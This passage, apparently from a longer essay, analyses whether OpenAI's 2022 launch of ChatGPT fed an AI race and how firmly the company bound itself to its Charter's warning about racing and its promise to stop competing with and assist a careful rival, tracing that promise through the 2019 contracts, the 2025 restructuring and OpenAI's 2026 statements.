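A paper by three employees doesn't establish what the company's leaders knew. By the time of the launch, Miles Brundage was still at OpenAI, but Askell had left for Anthropic, as had Jack Clark, who is thanked in the paper for his comments. Helen Toner, who joined the board two years after the paper, is also thanked in it. At least one director therefore knew the argument well, but she couldn't have applied it to ChatGPT beforehand, because she learned of the launch from Twitter.

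### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-3 and the API had made the field somewhat more competitive. Altman expected at least one of OpenAI's moves to have the opposite effect. Willison quotes an email that Altman sent to the board on 1 October, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. In it, Altman wrote that the move "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to raise money.

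Altman may not have been writing about ChatGPT, but the email shows that two months before the launch he considered it part of his job to predict how other developers would respond to OpenAI and to tell the board. If he expected ChatGPT to discourage competitors, he was badly wrong. He would have had some reason to want fewer competitors, since they usually mean less danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A critic could reply that moving early to keep others out is a way of racing.

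There is good evidence that OpenAI expected a small response to ChatGPT. In the staff betting pool, the highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week. On launch day Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release", though he also predicted that talking to computers would be "a big deal". According to a Forbes report that Willison mentions, OpenAI nearly didn't release the chatbot.

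The people who worked on ChatGPT remember being surprised by its popularity. Schulman, quoted in Willison (2025), expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. A plausible reason, given by his colleague Sandhini Agarwal, is that people who spend all their time on the models forget how striking they seem to everyone else. A chat window may have looked like a minor improvement to someone who had been using GPT-3.5 for months and had probably seen GPT-4.

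People at OpenAI may recall being surprised because it suits them, and the betting pool comes from one employee's account, which doesn't identify who took part. But the modest announcement dates from the launch itself, and a company that expected 100 million users would probably have told its board. The failure to tell the directors is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought the launch was minor. It hardly excuses them for overlooking a race, because they could easily have asked the directors whether anyone saw one coming.

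In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman recalled that OpenAI had noticed how much developers enjoyed talking to its model on a test page. It built a demo to "show people something important about the future" and to help make its models better and safer. He wrote that OpenAI had "always" known, "abstractly", that the AI revolution would begin at some tipping point, but had not known which moment it would be and was surprised that it turned out to be the launch of ChatGPT.

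His surprise is believable because it fits the evidence from 2022, but it excuses less than it seems to. If OpenAI had expected one of its next ten releases to be the tipping point, without knowing which, each would have had a one-in-ten chance. That is high enough to consider the possibility before every release, and a free chatbot for the general public should have had a higher chance than most.

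Even so, Altman was describing the start of a revolution he had hoped for, not a dangerous race. He may have expected the technology to become popular suddenly without considering how that would affect other companies' safety reviews. OpenAI wrote more directly about that danger when it released GPT-4.

### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began planning its release that month, so it was preparing a much more capable model when it launched ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, discussed the risk that "racing dynamics" would lead to "a decline in safety standards, the diffusion of bad norms, and accelerated AI timelines". OpenAI called this acceleration risk and gave it as one reason for spending months on safety work before releasing GPT-4.

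In a footnote to this discussion, OpenAI quoted the Charter's passage on racing, including the words "late-stage AGI development". It thought the passage relevant even though nobody at the company claimed that the model it was releasing was AGI. This is better evidence for a broad reading of the warning than anything in its February essay, though OpenAI may have cited the Charter simply as background, and it was writing more than three months after ChatGPT came out.

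OpenAI had recruited forecasters with a good record in forecasting competitions to estimate how changing the timing of GPT-4's release, its publicity or the way OpenAI would sell it would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI did not publish the size of either effect and described its forecasting method as "still experimental".

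OpenAI separately studied how GPT-4 might affect relations between countries. It concluded that the most likely effect was an increase in demand for competing products abroad, similar to the increase ChatGPT had just caused for competing chatbots in the United States.

OpenAI wrote that it had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet publicity could do little to limit acceleration, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It didn't name the deployments, but ChatGPT fits the description better than anything else OpenAI had released. The company had announced the chatbot quietly, and its main novelty was how easy the model was to use.

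If OpenAI learned this only from ChatGPT, that supports its claim to have been surprised. But the sentence also suggests that OpenAI may have kept the announcement of ChatGPT quiet partly to avoid alarming competitors. If so, it had recognised the danger of a race and taken a precaution that failed. It may equally have kept the announcement quiet because it thought it had little to announce.

It is unclear when OpenAI consulted the forecasters. They compared quieter publicity with the release of GPT-3 in 2020, which would have been an odd choice just after ChatGPT took off. This slightly suggests that the work began before 30 November. If so, OpenAI had people ready to forecast a race and could have asked them about ChatGPT too. If it consulted them only afterwards, the forecasts show that it responded to what had happened, but not that it had a way to forecast a race when it launched ChatGPT.

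### Recklessness, negligence or excuse

People at OpenAI knew that releases could feed races. The 2019 paper explained how competition wears down safety, Hilton had seen GPT-3 encourage competitors, and Altman was predicting rivals' reactions in October 2022. This doesn't prove that they were reckless, because someone can know that releases can feed races without believing that a particular release probably will.

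OpenAI also did not expect ChatGPT to have such large effects. Its staff seem to have thought they were releasing a demo for a modest audience. These low expectations count strongly against a charge of recklessness, but they are a weaker defence against one of negligence. Courts often hold a careless person responsible for the full extent of the harm he causes, provided he could have foreseen harm of that kind. Morally, even a small chance of starting a race calls for some care, especially if the care takes little effort.

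It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI assessed the chance that ChatGPT would speed up the company's competitors. No such assessment from before the launch has become public, but this is weak evidence that none was made, since companies rarely publish their internal discussions. The table shows how the blame would differ, assuming the launch did harm by feeding a race.

| What OpenAI's leaders did before the launch | How this affects blame |
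|---|---|
| Thought a race was likely and launched anyway, mainly to be first | Recklessness |
| Considered the danger and, on reasonable grounds, thought it very small | Excuse |
| Saw some danger and relied on quiet publicity without asking whether it would work | Mild negligence |
| Never considered the danger | Negligence, if asking would have been easy and might have changed the launch |

OpenAI reportedly released ChatGPT to avoid being upstaged, which suggests recklessness, but a company can fear being overtaken by a rival without expecting to start a race. OpenAI also had a respectable reason to launch, which was to get feedback from users. It later used answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false to help train GPT-4 to make fewer things up. Taking a risk for that kind of benefit is less likely to be reckless, although a smaller launch could have provided much of the same feedback.

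OpenAI could have limited ChatGPT to 200,000 users at first. That was double its staff's highest guess, so they would have expected the cap to turn no one away. If they were wrong, the cap would have given OpenAI some time to think. The company already knew the idea from releasing GPT-2 in stages. A waiting list might have attracted attention of its own, and a competitor could have launched without one. But a cap is a reasonable thing to expect of a company whose researchers had written about races, and this makes it more plausible that OpenAI was negligent than that it was reckless or fully excused.

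OpenAI also couldn't claim surprise for long. Within a week it knew that its expectations had been wrong, and by the end of December Google had declared its code red. When OpenAI let other companies build ChatGPT into their own products in March 2023, it could no longer have thought of ChatGPT as a demo with a small audience. A pause might have done little to calm its competitors by then, but OpenAI went ahead knowing how they had reacted to the launch.

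## How firmly OpenAI bound itself to the Charter

Critics accuse OpenAI of carelessness, and some also accuse it of breaking its word or of pretending to hold a standard it didn't. The last two charges depend on whether the Charter was a commitment or an aspiration. Evidence from before November 2022 matters most, because the launch could break only a commitment OpenAI had already made. OpenAI's later conduct can't add to what it had promised, though it can help show whether OpenAI meant what it wrote.

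### The drafting of the Charter

OpenAI seems to have taken some trouble over the Charter. It introduced the document as "the strategy we've refined over the past two years" and mentioned feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. Few companies would take that much care over a slogan. But calling it a "strategy" makes it harder for critics to argue that OpenAI broke a promise, because people expect strategies to be revised.

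Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, argued for the promise to step aside. According to Tech Brew, his notes show that he wanted a "merge and assist" clause. Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a company that came closer to building AGI safely, and would give that company its resources. The published version mentions neither a merger nor resources, but it does say "we commit", and given Amodei's efforts, that wording was probably deliberate. We can't tell from his notes whether everyone who approved the words took them as seriously as he did.

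In a December 2018 interview, eight months after OpenAI published the Charter, Altman said that "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that". Not for Private Gain (2025), a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the interview. Altman was talking about things OpenAI wouldn't do for any amount of money, not about races. Even so, he was inviting the public to rely on the Charter, and on Scanlon's theory, a promise is binding because it gives people assurance. OpenAI would find it hard to argue now that nobody was supposed to rely on the Charter.

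OpenAI's employees apparently took the Charter very seriously. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at the company's office for a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarised her findings, saying that the Charter had a "quasi-religious quality" and that the company behaved differently in private from what it professed in public. The two descriptions are compatible, since people can revere a document without following it. But the first makes it unlikely that OpenAI's leaders had simply forgotten the Charter by 2022.

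### The Charter in the 2019 company

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it wrote the Charter into the company's contracts. Under the operating agreement, which Not for Private Gain (2025) quoted in a follow-up letter, the company's duties to the mission and to the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Every investor and employee had to accept that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. When asked why OpenAI hadn't become a public benefit corporation, a standard type of company with a social purpose, Greg Brockman replied that it had needed to write its own rules. The first one he listed was "Fiduciary duty to the charter".

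This is very different from Cigna's code of ethics, which the court called puffery, because Cigna didn't ask its shareholders to give up money for the sake of integrity.

However, these terms did more to protect OpenAI from its investors than to protect the public. If OpenAI had stepped aside for a careful rival in 2021 and an investor's $10 million stake had become worthless, he would have had little ground for complaint, because he had agreed to the terms. If OpenAI had instead ignored the Charter and his stake had grown to $1 billion, he would not have wanted to complain, and members of the public who objected would not have been parties to the contract. Enforcement would have fallen to the nonprofit's board, which Toner recalled had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, or to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there.

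The contracts still matter in assigning blame because they remove a common excuse for a hasty launch, that the company owed its investors a return. OpenAI had arranged its affairs so that it would never need this excuse.

They don't make the warning more precise, though. The operating agreement gave priority to the Charter's principles as a group, and those include staying at the cutting edge, so an executive who wanted to launch ChatGPT quickly could have cited the Charter in support.

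### Microsoft's reported veto

When Microsoft was negotiating its first $1 billion investment in 2019, Amodei also tried to protect the promise to step aside. According to a *New Yorker* account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the merge-and-assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

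Amodei now runs a competitor, so he has reasons to remember this unflatteringly. But he was describing the text of a contract, which other people could check, so he is less likely to have made it up.

If he is right, the veto conflicted with part of the promise. OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped the other project without a merger, by cancelling its training runs and lending its researchers. Microsoft could only have blocked a merger, the most complete form of help. But OpenAI had described a merger as its plan in March 2019, only three months earlier. Agreeing to the veto didn't break the promise, but it meant that OpenAI would need Microsoft's consent to carry out that plan.

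Amodei's figure of "eighty per cent" seems too high for one commitment among four principles, unless he was weighing them by importance. Microsoft also had no contractual right to AGI itself, so OpenAI had not sold everything the Charter was meant to protect.

The veto has little direct bearing on ChatGPT, since OpenAI had nobody to merge with under the Charter in November 2022. But it is evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because more than three years before the launch, its leaders may have been willing to accept money in exchange for some of their power to keep the promise.

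### Appeals to the Charter in 2023

OpenAI continued to treat the Charter as current after the launch. It cited the Charter's passage on racing in its February 2023 essay and again in the GPT-4 system card. Not for Private Gain noted that in March, Altman described OpenAI's ability to stop competing with another organisation and start assisting it as a benefit of nonprofit control. In May he listed OpenAI's safeguards for the US Senate, including nonprofit control, capped profits and a mostly independent board. The list, as quoted in Not for Private Gain, included the nonprofit's mission but not the Charter.

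These statements are evidence that OpenAI hadn't abandoned the promise by the spring of 2023. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would have kept it, because a promise to stop competing requires no sacrifice until a rival meets the Charter's conditions.

OpenAI did briefly consider joining a rival that November, but the idea didn't get far. After the directors removed Altman, they approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic, as Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, later testified that Anthropic was excited at first, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

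The directors hoped that a merger would persuade Amodei to replace Altman, and their need for a chief executive by Monday is enough to explain why they called him. Although the approach looks like the directors keeping the Charter's promise, it shows only that the people in charge could imagine giving up OpenAI's independence.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The proposal didn't mention the Charter. After discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

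OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits. It explained that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not among "many great AGI companies". The growth in the number of companies also undermines the promise to step aside. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team's withdrawal ends a race between two but hardly affects a race among five. OpenAI could have made a reasonable case in public that the promise no longer suited the industry.

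OpenAI instead quoted the parts of the Charter that helped it. Later that month it answered a petition in which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cited the Charter in its account of OpenAI's founding, for the mission and for the need to be on the cutting edge. Selective quotation is normal in a legal letter, so it doesn't prove much about OpenAI's sincerity.

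In the letter, OpenAI also described its competitors as companies without a charitable commitment to AGI that benefits everyone, and gave xAI, Meta and Google as examples. If a developer needs a charitable mission to count as "value-aligned", OpenAI has almost no one to step aside for. OpenAI also quoted, with approval, former employees who had called its nonprofit-controlled structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". They were writing about the structure, not the warning, but the quotation supports the claim that OpenAI gained something from its public commitments. Critics need that claim to argue that OpenAI kept benefits it hadn't earned.

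Both attorneys general made the Charter a condition of allowing the restructuring, though in different words. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company "will publish" the Charter, which it described as containing the principles the company will use.

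| Document | What OpenAI accepted about the Charter |
|---|---|
| Operating agreement, from 2019 | The duty to its principles comes before profit |
| Delaware's condition, October 2025 | The new company will use its principles |
| Agreement with California, October 2025 | The new company will publish it |
| New company's certificate of incorporation | The mission is included, but the stop-and-assist commitment is not |

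A duty to publish a principle is weaker than a duty to follow it. A restaurant required to display its hygiene rules could do so and still have a filthy kitchen. The operative verb in California's wording is "publish", although a court might read it as requiring OpenAI to follow the principles too, since OpenAI described them as ones that the company "will use".

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group Not for Private Gain considered that OpenAI had re-adopted the Charter and renewed its promise to step aside. It quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who had called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI had not put the promise in the new company's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company and sets its basic rules, and the group said the promise would legally bind the company only if it did.

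California can still enforce its agreement with OpenAI in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end that agreement without the state's written consent. But OpenAI may be free to change the Charter. The nonprofit has to give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's rights over the company, or a move of either headquarters out of California. That list doesn't include rewriting the Charter, even to withdraw the promise to leave a race.

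The strongest protection in the new arrangement is independent of the Charter. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A committee of the nonprofit can also stop a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. A similar committee in 2022 could have held ChatGPT back if it had regarded a race as a safety problem.

The nonprofit also gained a reason to favour speed, because it will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not for Private Gain warned that this could influence the committee's decisions about releases. It also urged OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the promise to step aside. More than seven years after OpenAI made that promise, its critics still didn't know who would judge a rival's progress or what help OpenAI would give.

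So the restructuring is mixed evidence of OpenAI's sincerity about the Charter. OpenAI accepted the Charter again when it could have fought over it, but Delaware's lawyer called this a concession, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't eager to offer it.

Critics have also pointed out that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. But the word never appeared in the Charter's one-sentence mission or in the statement of purpose in the articles of incorporation that OpenAI filed in 2020, so the change brought the tax filings closer to those documents. OpenAI's promise to do the research needed to make AGI safe appears elsewhere in the Charter, and changing a tax filing doesn't revoke it. The deletion looks bad, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities had changed.

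### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April and May 2026 but did not settle how far the company's early promises bound it. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had made the promises or broken them.

Musk sued over OpenAI's nonprofit status, not the Charter's warning. The case ended because of a missed deadline, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can cite it as proof of whether the company kept its word. Missing a deadline to sue also doesn't cancel any moral obligation OpenAI had.

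### The promise to step aside in 2026

An essay published in March 2026 argued that OpenAI's rivals had already met the Charter's triggering condition, so OpenAI should stop competing. The argument was much more plausible by then than it would have been in 2022, because AI systems were far more capable and OpenAI had close competitors. Altman had predicted that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

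That prediction falls just outside the Charter's two-year window, since in March 2026 the end of the term was nearly three years away. The AI Futures Project's April forecasts also fall outside it. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, a milestone before AGI, was slightly more than two years away. These forecasts also cover the whole field, while the Charter requires one particular project to be careful, be ahead of OpenAI, and have a better-than-even chance of success.

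The essay's argument could get stronger with time. If Altman still holds his prediction in January 2027, he will be predicting a better-than-even chance that someone builds AGI within two years. OpenAI would then have to explain which of the other requirements its rivals fail to meet. It could say that it expects to build AGI first, or that none of its rivals is value-aligned. But it could no longer easily say that the chance of AGI within two years is too low to meet its own "typical triggering condition".

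On 26 April OpenAI published "Our principles", in which Altman set out five principles for the company's work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described him as rewriting OpenAI's principles. The new text omits the stop-and-assist commitment, but in it OpenAI still expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

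This is broader but weaker than the old promise. OpenAI no longer has to wait for a single rival to come close to AGI before it cooperates, and working together before anyone proceeds would directly address the original worry about races. But Altman wrote "we expect" where the Charter has "we commit", and collaborating with competitors doesn't require anyone to stop competing.

Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't mention the Charter or explain what had happened to the commitment. If the new principles replaced the commitment, he failed to keep his promise in the same document where he made it. Otherwise the commitment still stands, and OpenAI could have prevented a good deal of confusion by adding a sentence to say so.

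The second reading fits the record better. Press reports said the commitment had been removed, but the warning, the promise and the triggering condition were all still on OpenAI's Charter page in mid-August. A company would normally take a withdrawn promise off its website, but OpenAI had agreed with California that the new company would publish the Charter, so removing the page could have caused legal trouble. The page is good evidence that the commitment was formally in force, but much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to act on it.

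OpenAI returned to the subject of races in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, exactly four years after it launched ChatGPT. Altman and Brockman wrote the essay, which followed a similar proposal eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The essay proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold of capability, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that it could still monitor its models.

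OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, while a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity would be easier for outsiders to check than a "better-than-even chance" of building AGI, provided every company tested its models on the same text and counted words in the same way.

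OpenAI wrote that it wanted a competitive industry with room for many successful companies, not a race that only one of them could win. The Charter expressed a similar worry, but where OpenAI proposed in 2018 to make a race safer by leaving it, in 2026 it wanted developers to keep competing under shared rules so that the careful ones wouldn't fall behind. It pointed out that its own pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost".

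Shared limits may well be the better idea when there are many developers, and a promise to step aside doesn't help if every competitor is equally reckless. But shared limits are easier to propose than to follow, and they need other companies to agree first. Under the Charter, OpenAI would have had to keep its promise on its own once a suitable rival appeared. To its credit, OpenAI published its progress on perplexity without waiting for other companies, even though it considered the figures commercially sensitive.

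The essay counts somewhat in favour of OpenAI's sincerity about races, because companies don't usually ask for limits on their main product. But it is weak evidence about how OpenAI acted in November 2022, because the company's concern could be sincere and still have developed later.

### A concern, a promise and an aim

OpenAI bound itself more firmly to some parts of the Charter than to others. It introduced all four principles with the words "we commit", but a principle can require very little even when a company commits to it. The table lists the most relevant parts separately.

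| Part of the Charter | OpenAI's words | What would go against it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | "We are concerned" | Giving races no weight in an important decision |
| The stop-and-assist commitment | "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting" | Refusing to help a rival that OpenAI believes has qualified |
| Technical leadership | "we'll strive to lead" | No longer trying to lead |
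| Duty to humanity | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Putting investors or staff ahead of the public |

The warning is closest to an aspiration. OpenAI told the public what worried it, and readers could reasonably expect at most that it would keep that worry in mind when it mattered. The 2019 contracts and Altman's invitation to the public make this modest expectation fair. OpenAI met it if the people who approved ChatGPT's launch thought about a race and decided that the risk was small, however badly they judged, but fell short if nobody raised the matter.

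The stop-and-assist commitment is a promise in the ordinary sense. OpenAI worded it as a promise, addressed it to the public, and specified what it would do. Calling the Charter a "strategy" doesn't change that. The promise may have become harder to keep in 2019, if Microsoft could block a merger, but OpenAI continued to make it.

The commitment's weak point is that OpenAI decides whether it applies. OpenAI judges whether another project shares its values, is careful and is close enough to AGI, and would then negotiate the details case by case. A rival can't claim OpenAI's help as a right. OpenAI would lose its position in the industry if it decided that a rival qualified, so it has an incentive to decide that none does.

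Although the promise depended on OpenAI's own opinion of its rivals, OpenAI still owed the world an honest judgement. Outsiders couldn't prove what it thought, and it would be tempted to decide that no rival qualified. But if it believed that one did and failed to act, it would break its word. In November 2022 an honest judgement would have been that none qualified, so the firmest commitment in the Charter's passage on racing didn't require OpenAI to do anything on the day it launched ChatGPT.
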